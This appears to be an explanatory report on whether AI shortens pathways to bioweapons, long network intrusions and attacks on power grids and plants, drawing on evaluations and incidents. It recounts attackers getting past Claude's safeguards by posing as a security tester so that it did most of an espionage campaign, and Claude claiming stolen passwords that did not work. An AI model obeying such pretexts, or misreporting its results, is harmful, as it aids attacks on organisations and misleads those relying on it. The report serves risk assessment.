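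Newer models still have trouble choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each agent to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria based on the laboratory's own decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had much of the knowledge they needed. The company behind the test ran each agent only once per task, and a laboratory's decision may not be the only good one. But the result suggests that someone who knows roughly where to look would get more from these models than a novice.

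### What Anthropic's thresholds cover

Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers helping with novel weapons that could do far more damage, for which specialised AI design tools may also matter. In May 2025, under an older version of its rules, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give the kind of help CB-1 now describes.

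The judgements have since become harder. Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes with moderate resources. The company warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". In the June 2026 system card, the safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2.

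These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they fail to rule out a danger rather than show that it exists. They also concern well-resourced groups, which already have staff, money and time, while the Hong trial tested novices working alone for eight weeks. An AI that cannot get a beginner through the work might still save an experienced team months. Zhang argues that evaluators should state in advance what they assume about attackers, including their organisation, finances and time horizon.

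### Does hands-on work keep the pathway long?

Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. She holds that new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. The low completion rates in the Hong trial support her view, as does the Ginkgo project, which took six months even with a robotic laboratory and a professional staff.

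Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue the opposite in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They say the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is weak protection. In the trial, 55% of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, which fits this view. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But far fewer novices could complete all three core tasks, even in simplified form, so learning the foundations does not show that someone can finish the whole project.

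Brief expert advice could shorten long physical work. Suppose a laboratory project has four stages, each attempt at a stage takes two weeks, and one attempt in five succeeds. Each stage then takes an average of 1/0.2 = 5 attempts, and the project takes an average of 40 weeks. If ten minutes of advice before each attempt raised the success rate to two in five, the average would fall to 20 weeks, and the adviser would spend less than two hours in total, on average. If advice made every attempt succeed, the project would take eight weeks, the minimum for four two-week stages.

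The calculation assumes that failures come from mistakes an adviser can correct, but a person with unsteady hands might get correct advice ten times and still fail. The calculation also leaves out acquisition, delivery and the risk of discovery. In Aum's case, though, years of failed attempts took far more time than any unavoidable wait for results, and better advice might have prevented some of those failures. Hands-on work takes a minimum amount of time, which could be much shorter than the historical record suggests.

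Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment, so the person making the request needs less practical expertise. However, people built the laboratory, supplied the materials and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner also notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it. Laboratory operators can also refuse suspicious requests.

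Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage, and 2026 models probably give a larger one of unknown size. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, told The Irish Times that a large-scale bioweapon incident could happen within a year. The published trials do not support that timeline, but they cannot rule it out, particularly for people who already have laboratory experience.

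Neither side of the argument requires the AI to be persistent. In the 40-week project, an AI that retained nothing between conversations could still halve the time.

The table sets out the pathway on the four measures of length.

| Measure | Past programmes and trials | What AI seems to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Many: the Hong trial tracked 22 in four tasks, without acquisition or delivery | Little, unless an automated laboratory takes some over |
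| Skilled working time | From a small group over about five years to tens of thousands of people over two decades | Writing a laboratory plan falls from hours to seconds; bench work changes less |
| Calendar time | Years, much of it spent on failed attempts | Fewer failures could shorten it, but the wait for each result remains |
| Who holds the goal between steps | A cult's leaders or a state | Nothing so far: people can supply all the persistence |

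## Can an AI carry out a long network intrusion from start to finish?

An AI could in principle carry out every step of a network intrusion itself, because the work doesn't require growing cultures or buying much equipment. Some intruders, however, spend months or even years inside a network. AI can speed up the skilled part of their work, but they spend much of the time waiting or deliberately moving slowly.

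### Why intrusions take time

An intruder first has to find a way in, perhaps by looking for a flaw in a company's software or phoning its staff until one gives away a password. The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want, so they have to learn how the network is connected, collect more passwords and move from one machine to the next. A wrong guess can delay them by days.

Avoiding attention slows intruders further. Careful ones copy the habits of the company's administrators and use software already on its machines, because a burst of unusual activity could give them away. They may also have to wait for a holiday weekend, an order from their superiors, or a document that nobody has written yet.

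How long intruders stay in a network depends on their goal. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminal groups trying to do their damage quickly, while espionage groups try to stay hidden for as long as possible.

Some criminals also split the work, with one group breaking in and passing its access to a partner. This happened in 9% of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median time before the partner had access fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, apparently because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's software straight away. The partner may not start work immediately, and in one case about 70 minutes passed before it did anything. Neither group has to carry out the whole attack, and an AI could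 take over either group's share.

### What dwell time measures

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before someone detects them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the global median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Zhang gives the distribution behind that median.

| Time before detection | Share of intrusions in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A week or less | 42% |
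| 8 to 30 days | 20% |
| 31 days to six months | 27% |
| Six months to a year | 6% |
| More than a year | 6% |

About 12% of the intrusions lasted more than six months. The median length was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so they can no longer find out how these intruders got in.

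These figures count elapsed days, which can include very little work. A hidden program can sit on a machine for a year while the attacker checks on it for ten minutes a month. The figures also start when the attacker enters the network, so they leave out earlier preparation. Zhang points out that this preparation may leave few or no traces, whereas investigators can often reconstruct the preparation for physical terrorism from purchases, camera footage and witnesses.

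The event that ends dwell time also varies. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, and Mandiant found that the attackers themselves alerted the victim in 44% of these cases. Dwell time then measures roughly how long the attackers needed, while in most other cases it measures how long the defenders took to notice, which was about nine days when a company found the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider told it.

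SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* gives the median for 2015 as 146 days. Better detection and the growth of ransomware could explain much of the fall since then, so it doesn't mean that intruders work ten times as fast. Mandiant's data also leaves out undiscovered intrusions, so the longest ones are probably more common than the table shows.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether AI can do the skilled work. Anterola and colleagues took their 0.60 success rate from this network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the AI starts without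 any passwords.

AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten runs. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, so they typically got past halfway before stalling.

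In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. AISI had first reported two of ten for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few runs, the gap between three and six could be due to chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview was probably better, because it also finished AISI's simulated industrial network, which no model had done before.

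In a chain this long, a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard, finishing three runs in ten would take a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing six in ten would take about 98.4%. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that recent models would do better with more tokens.

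AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it access. AISI also explained why real networks may be harder:

- nobody was defending the simulated network, and it lacked common defensive software;
- the model paid no penalty for doing things that would set off an alarm;
- the attack began with access to the network, so the model didn't have to get in from outside.

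The head start may be the most important of these limits, because it skips most of the early work that made up more than half the cost in the Google DeepMind study.

### Stronger defences

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, including software that automatically blocks suspicious programs, and AISI didn't plant a route for an attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

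Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but even that is much better than the earlier models managed on an easier network.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models had to form ideas about how the systems worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the fastest run took just over five hours.

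AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. Again, there was no security team. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that should have taken work to reach, though they still had no passwords. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on.

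AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum, because bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

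Two other research teams have tested AI against some form of active resistance. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders that could strengthen the network and respond to intrusions during the attack. The attackers achieved 41% to 100% of their objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% with them. The defenders reduced the number of machines captured on one network from all 16 to none, and on another the attackers progressed a third as fast and captured 45% fewer machines.

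The defenders also made serious mistakes. A smaller model spotted the attacker ten times sooner than a leading model did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics and were testing the company's own model. Some contests lasted only an hour, which would hide any advantage an attacker gained from patience.

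*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks, some with decoy machines and defensive software. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, completed 31.7% of the tasks that come after breaking in. The systems often interacted with the decoys, left signs that could alert defenders, or failed partway through a sequence of steps. These results predate the Astra models, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

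Liu and colleagues also tested how well the same system could find a way in. It found and exploited only 16.1% of the flaws in a set of real web applications, but that amounts to about 18 flaws across 15 applications, and an intruder may need only one if it's serious enough.

### Speed and the risk of detection

Whether a fast intruder is less likely to be caught than a slow one depends partly on whether the risk of detection builds up with each day or with each action. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of noticing a quiet intruder on any given day. An intruder who stays for 122 days has a 0.99¹²² ≈ 29% chance of going unnoticed. An AI that is ten times as likely to be noticed on a given day, but finishes in one day, has a 90% chance.

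Suppose that each action has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm. An intruder who takes 32 actions has a 0.98³² ≈ 52% chance of going unnoticed, however fast they work. If an AI needs three tries at each step, that chance falls to 0.98⁹⁶ ≈ 14%. So although retries help an AI a lot on a network without defenders, they would make it more likely to be detected here.

Real networks probably combine both kinds of risk, and an alarm doesn't stop an intruder until someone acts on it. In Mandiant's data, companies that found intruders themselves took about nine days to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than one day. An AI working at that pace could finish before many real companies responded, but they might also notice it much sooner than they would notice a careful human.

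### Who keeps the intrusion going

An AI's ability to keep working depends heavily on the software around the model. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals and several AI systems to look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. One AI system, ARTEMIS, keeps a task list and notes. When a session ends, it summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and carries on from the summary. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours because that was how long they had asked the professionals to work.

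With GPT-5 as its model, ARTEMIS outperformed half the ten professionals. The same model in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding software, stopped in under 20 minutes and outperformed only two. A second version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, outperformed nine. All participants had authorised accounts, and the university's IT staff knew about the test. The test therefore shows that AI can search a real network for hours, but not that it can do so without being detected.

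In November 2025 Anthropic reported the best-known case of real attackers relying on an AI in this way. It said that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded against a few of them.

The operators chose the targets and built a system that broke each attack into tasks. They got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then did most of the practical work, such as surveying networks, finding flaws, trying out stolen passwords and sorting the data it collected. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of this work at 80–90%, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

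Those decisions included whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The system also kept records that let a campaign resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. The AI therefore pursued the goal for hours at a time, while people and their software moved the campaign from one stage to the next.

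Several security researchers doubted that the AI had acted so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new, and Anthropic acknowledged that they relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other companies to look for in their systems, which made the account hard to check.

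Anthropic's own findings support some of this scepticism. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The 80–90% figure is also only a share of the work, and a few human decisions could matter more than thousands of automated actions. But the critics' doubts are about what models could do in 2025. The Zero Energy runs make it much more plausible that a model can work independently for hours, even if Anthropic overstated how independently Claude worked in this case.

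Such attacks were not yet typical in 2025. Mandiant does not consider it the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers have more recently used AI in separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but it doesn't describe how much of the work the AI did.

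### Which part of a long campaign AI replaces

The 20 hours of human work in The Last Ones come to two and a half working days. If a 122-day espionage operation contained the same amount of skilled work, it would still take 119 and a half days with an AI that did that work instantly. Spies often want information that doesn't exist yet, so they have to wait for it however fast they work.

The AI may have very little to do in those remaining days. A hidden program can keep the access open, and a person can return once a week to see what it has collected. When the company replaces a machine or changes its passwords, a patient employee of an intelligence service could respond, or an AI agent restarted for an hour at a time. A limit on how long an AI can run would therefore barely affect this part of the campaign.

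A criminal who wants to steal data or demand a ransom may not need to wait long inside the network. If the company is small and nobody is watching its network closely, a fast AI could do nearly all the work after entry. It might also find the way in, though AISI's tests have not shown this. The published results don't yet show whether it could do the same against an experienced human security team that was looking for it.

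| Measure | Simulated company networks | A long espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | 32 in The Last Ones | Unknown, and they include getting in |
| Skilled working time | About 20 hours for The Last Ones | Unknown, because preparation leaves few traces |
| Calendar time | Typically 15 to 43 hours for the Astra models on Zero Energy | Median of 122 days from entry to detection |
| Who holds the goal between steps | The AI, after researchers set it | Usually people; in GTG-1002, the AI for hours at a time and people between stages |

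## How much of an attack on a power grid or plant is preparation, and how much is the final command?

Attacks on power grids and industrial plants usually begin as ordinary network intrusions. To cut power or break a machine, the attackers still have to reach the industrial control system, the computers that operate physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines, and work out what to make it do. In the best-documented blackouts caused by such attacks, the attackers prepared for months and then cut the power within minutes.

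### The two-stage model

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) adapts Lockheed Martin's kill chain to attacks on industrial control systems. It splits an attack into an intrusion, which resembles espionage, and the engineering work of developing, testing and delivering an effect on the physical process.

The intrusion goes through much the same stages as any other, but the attackers also look for a route to the control system and collect information about the plant. Much of that information is on ordinary office computers or with suppliers. The attackers can skip most of these steps if the company has connected its control system directly to the internet.

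Attackers usually do the engineering work on their own computers, using what they stole from the company, so the company has little chance of noticing it. Attackers who want to cause serious damage may buy the same equipment the company uses and test on it. Development and testing can delay the attack until long after the intrusion.

Attackers need to know the particular plant because its control system depends on the process it runs and the choices its designers made. Office computers at different companies mostly run the same few operating systems, so a method that works at one company often works at another. But an instruction that opens a valve at one plant might do nothing at the next, or a safety system might reverse it before any harm occurs.

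How much the attackers need to know depends on what they want. Assante and Lee consider disrupting a control system much easier than manipulating the process in a planned way or keeping the option of attacking again. An intruder who knows little can still do damage, because merely searching the network for machines can knock out sensitive equipment. A spy could therefore cause an outage by accident, as could an AI agent that explored a network quickly and carelessly.

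### Four attacks

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. Its developers were working on it by about 2005, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. The security company Symantec estimated that one version took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's.

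The control system at Natanz had no internet connection, so nobody could steer Stuxnet from outside. Its developers supplied all the judgement in advance, and the program had to identify the right equipment and act by itself. It changed the centrifuges' speed for short periods, waited for weeks, and did it again, while operators saw normal readings. It followed this fixed plan for longer than some human intruders stay in a network. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges within months.

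In Ukraine in December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers by hand from remote consoles. One of the three electricity companies they attacked lost 30 substations for about three hours. SANS and E-ISAC found that the attackers' malware helped them get in and slowed the recovery, but could not have caused the blackout by itself. The attackers also damaged substation equipment beyond repair, erased computers, and in one case flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

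The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their long study of the companies rather than their tools, and that this study let them coordinate an attack on several sites at once.

A year later, in December 2016, attackers used a program to send the commands automatically to a transmission substation near Kyiv. This cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity demand for around an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from electrical faults, so that Ukrainian engineers would damage the grid when they restored power. That attempt failed because of mistakes in the program. If Slowik is right, the attackers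 might have caused lasting damage if they had tested the program more.

The best timeline is for an attack in October 2022. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to Sandworm, a group in Russian military intelligence. The intruders were in the victim's network by June and may have reached its control system in July. They seem to have finished the industrial part of the attack by 23 September, after perhaps two months of work. They used it on 10 October, as Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure.

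Going by those dates, the attack may have been ready 17 days before the group launched it. Proska and colleagues suspect that the group was waiting for the right moment, but they lack the evidence to link the attack firmly to the missiles. Two days after the outage, the intruders erased computers in the victim's office network but not the control system's machines, even though they had tried to remove other traces from those machines. This may mean that separate teams did the two jobs with little coordination.

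| Attack | Preparation | Final act | Affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Years | Short changes of speed, repeated over months | About 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Six months or more | Strikes on three companies within half an hour | About 225,000 customers | Hours, then at least two months of constrained operation |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Months, though the start date is unclear | Automated commands at one substation | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand | About an hour |
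| Ukraine, 2022 | About four months, including two for the industrial part | One set of commands | No published count | No published duration |

Sandworm's preparation time appears to have shrunk before attackers had much help from AI. Proska and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of functions already present in the victim's software, so it had to build less itself. They think Russia could quickly develop similar attacks on equipment from other manufacturers. Two months of preparation may still be too short for anyone else, because Sandworm had years of practice on Ukraine's infrastructure.

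### Access that nobody has used

Some intruders prepare and then stop. Assante and Lee describe one campaign in which attackers spent at least three years collecting information about control systems from thousands of sites. They point out that spying is often worth more to an attacker than sabotage, and that lasting access lets the attacker choose sabotage later.

The best-known current example is Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, US security agencies reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

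Dragos tracks an overlapping group as Voltzite, and found that it had been inside a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. In early 2026 Dragos reported that Voltzite had also reached engineering computers at US pipeline operators and taken configuration and alarm data, which could help it work out how to stop their operations. Taking pipeline alarm data is harder to explain as ordinary espionage than accessing office email would be, and suggests that the group has begun the engineering work.

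In this case, a state does the sustained work. If the Chinese government ever ordered an attack, the order might look like a single step, but it would depend on at least five years of other people's work.

### Why the final act did limited damage

The blackouts took more than one final command. In 2015, the attackers had to open many breakers, disable equipment and obstruct repairs at three companies almost simultaneously. In 2016 and 2022, the final step was short because they had automated the commands, but they had first spent months working out which ones to use at that site.

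The power cuts also fell short of the threshold for a catastrophe in the Californian and New York laws. No published account attributes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to any of them. The 2015 blackout would have caused $1 billion of damage only if the 225,000 customers had lost an average of about $4,400 each in a few hours. Some factories might have lost that much, but most households would not have. The effects of the 2022 outage are harder to separate from those of the missiles.

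A longer blackout could easily pass the floor. During a winter storm in February 2021, more than four million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, many of them for days, and state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The Texas blackout wasn't caused by an attack, but it shows how much the harm depends on the length of an outage and the weather. Ukraine's companies restored power within hours by sending people to do the work their computers normally did.

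To keep the power off for days, an attacker would have to continually obstruct repairs, break equipment that takes a long time to replace, or hit many places at once. Breaking equipment can take only minutes, as the Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test that wrecked a large diesel generator using only malicious commands. But the researchers already knew which generator they were attacking and how it connected to the grid.

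Attacking many sites multiplies the engineering work. If each site took one team two months, as in Ukraine in 2022, fifty different sites would take that team more than eight years. States can hire more teams, up to a point. An AI that could do the engineering competently could run as fifty copies, so its largest effect might be to increase the number of sites attacked rather than to shorten the work on each one.

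### When the preparation is already done

If an attacker already has working access and knows the plant, the attack may take only one more competent step. The same is true if a company gives an AI system authority over its controls. The AI then has no network to break into, and the company has probably given it the plant's documents and live readings because the AI needs them for its job.

Companies have already begun to do this. Google has let an AI system directly control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, within limits set by human operators. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad have published guidance on adding AI to industrial control systems, according to WaterISAC, the US water industry's information-sharing centre. The guidance advises operators to start by understanding the particular risks that AI brings.

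A harmful instruction from such a system could be a mistake, with no goal behind it. It could also come from an outsider who has tricked the AI and so doesn't need to enter the control system. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes one response, a platform built by the US Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Electricity companies and their suppliers can attack an AI model there before using it, and measure how easily someone could manipulate it or make it leak data.

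A dangerous instruction may fail even if the AI sending it has authority over the controls. Many plants have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature goes too high, regardless of commands from the main computers. Assante and Lee warn that companies lose much of this protection when they put safety and control systems on the same network. If an AI could send one disastrous instruction by accident, an AI that plans only a short way ahead would be no safer than one that plans far ahead. In that case, the protection has to come from limits on what the plant allows the AI to do.

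### Where AI struggled on a simulated plant

AISI has tested whether an AI can carry out both the intrusion and the industrial part of an attack. Its simulated network, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The AI starts with access and faces no active defenders, as in The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test on a simulated company network.

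In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI said the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI reported that a later version of the model finished three of ten runs in May.

The obstacle in April was therefore in the intrusion, before the steps specific to an industrial attack. The May runs show that the newer version could also do those steps, at least in a simulation that AISI had built to be solvable. They do not show that it could work out how to disrupt an unfamiliar plant and test the method before using it, which took Sandworm about two months.

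The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty here. The May version finished The Last Ones twice as often as Cooling Tower, although The Last Ones has more than four times as many steps. If the steps within each network were equally hard, the May version's success rate per step would be about 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. Either Cooling Tower's seven steps are larger, or one or two of them are very hard.

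A model might stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that its results cannot distinguish between the two. Evaluators could learn more by starting fresh runs where earlier ones stopped. If the model stalled there again, it probably lacked the skill, and greater persistence would not have helped much.

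### Newer tests and a real attempt

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from a more realistic laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the laboratory as a mock factory with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The firm told the AI models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents, and they met all eight of its objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

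The models also recovered from setbacks. One altered the wrong copy of the operators' display, noticed that the screens hadn't changed, found the copy in use and succeeded on its next attempt. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models down. One controller rejected an instruction to stop, and a setting on another machine prevented a remote start, but the models often found another way around such obstacles.

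People approved each use of a software flaw and each physical action in advance, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models therefore did not act fully on their own, although the approvals seem to have been meant to keep the laboratory safe rather than to help them. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and it did not name the two models it used, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. Moving an arm and taking over a screen are also easier than causing planned damage to a chemical process or a power grid.

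An older study, CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process and fail less often, but would do little for less skilled ones. Booz Allen now thinks AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Its results support this for simple disruption, because the models worked out the network without expert guidance. The older prediction could still hold for planned physical damage.

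Written plans are weaker evidence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems and judged about 90% of the plans from the three best models workable. But some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Frenos said its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

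At least one real attacker has tried to use AI to reach a control system. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports Dragos's account of an attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey region. Inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment as a promising target and looked for a way through. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the controls.

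Other attackers have recently done physical damage, apparently without much difficulty. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing floods and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. The attacks suggest that some plants are much easier to disrupt than the Ukrainian cases imply, though none of the reported effects was close to the catastrophe floor.

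A limit on how long an AI can run would do little to stop a 16-minute attack. In that time, the model took many steps that depended on earlier ones and changed its approach when one failed, so even this short attack needed sustained agency.

| Measure | Attack from outside | Access or authority already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Many, including the intrusion, development and testing; seven in Cooling Tower, with entry given | As few as one, if safety systems do not stop it |
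| Skilled working time | About 2.5 to 5 person-years for one version of Stuxnet, without testers; unknown for the Ukrainian attacks | Minutes |
| Calendar time | From about four months to several years in the known cases; AI may shorten this greatly for simple disruption | Seconds to hours, though gaining the access may have taken years |
| Who holds the goal between steps | Usually a state; in the Booz Allen test, the AI for minutes at a time between human approvals | Whoever holds the access, or nobody if an authorised AI makes a mistake |

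## When can a single action set off a catastrophe?

An AI that already controls a plant might do great damage with one harmful instruction, and the same can happen far from power grids and factories. One act is enough to cause a catastrophe when four conditions hold:

- people have already built something capable of the destruction;
- whoever acts already has the authority or access to use it;
- nothing checks the act before it takes effect;
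- nobody can reverse the effect in time.

If a condition is missing, somebody has to make up for it by building a weapon, breaking in, disabling a safeguard or obstructing repairs, which makes the pathway longer.

### Where the conditions have held

Nuclear weapons show how much work it can take to meet the first condition. The United States employed more than 100,000 people for about three years to make the first atomic bombs. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, with missiles, submarines, aircraft and trained crews to deliver them. An order to launch would have no effect in a country that had none of these.

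The second condition held on a Germanwings flight in March 2015. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The plane hit a mountain about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board, three times the death threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Lubitz was already at the controls and knew how to fly, whereas a hijacker would have needed those skills and a way through the locked door. The lock also kept the captain from getting back in to stop him.

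In July 2024, a software failure caused widespread harm without anyone intending or planning it, because checks failed and the mistake was hard to undo. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. A bug in its checking software let the file through, and the company sent it to everyone at once instead of trying it on a small group first. About 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive a correction and had to be repaired by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Much of that was lost business, which may not count as damage under the two state laws.

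Self-spreading code can also be impossible to recall. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program in Ukraine, and it caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Publishing hazardous information is a single act that nobody can undo, but the harm still depends on someone else doing the remaining work.

### How people stopped the false alarms

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers check that the order is genuine, and launch crews work in pairs so that no one person can fire a missile. These checks protect well against an impostor or a rogue officer but much less against a genuine order based on a mistake, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. The best chance to catch a mistaken belief is therefore before the president decides.

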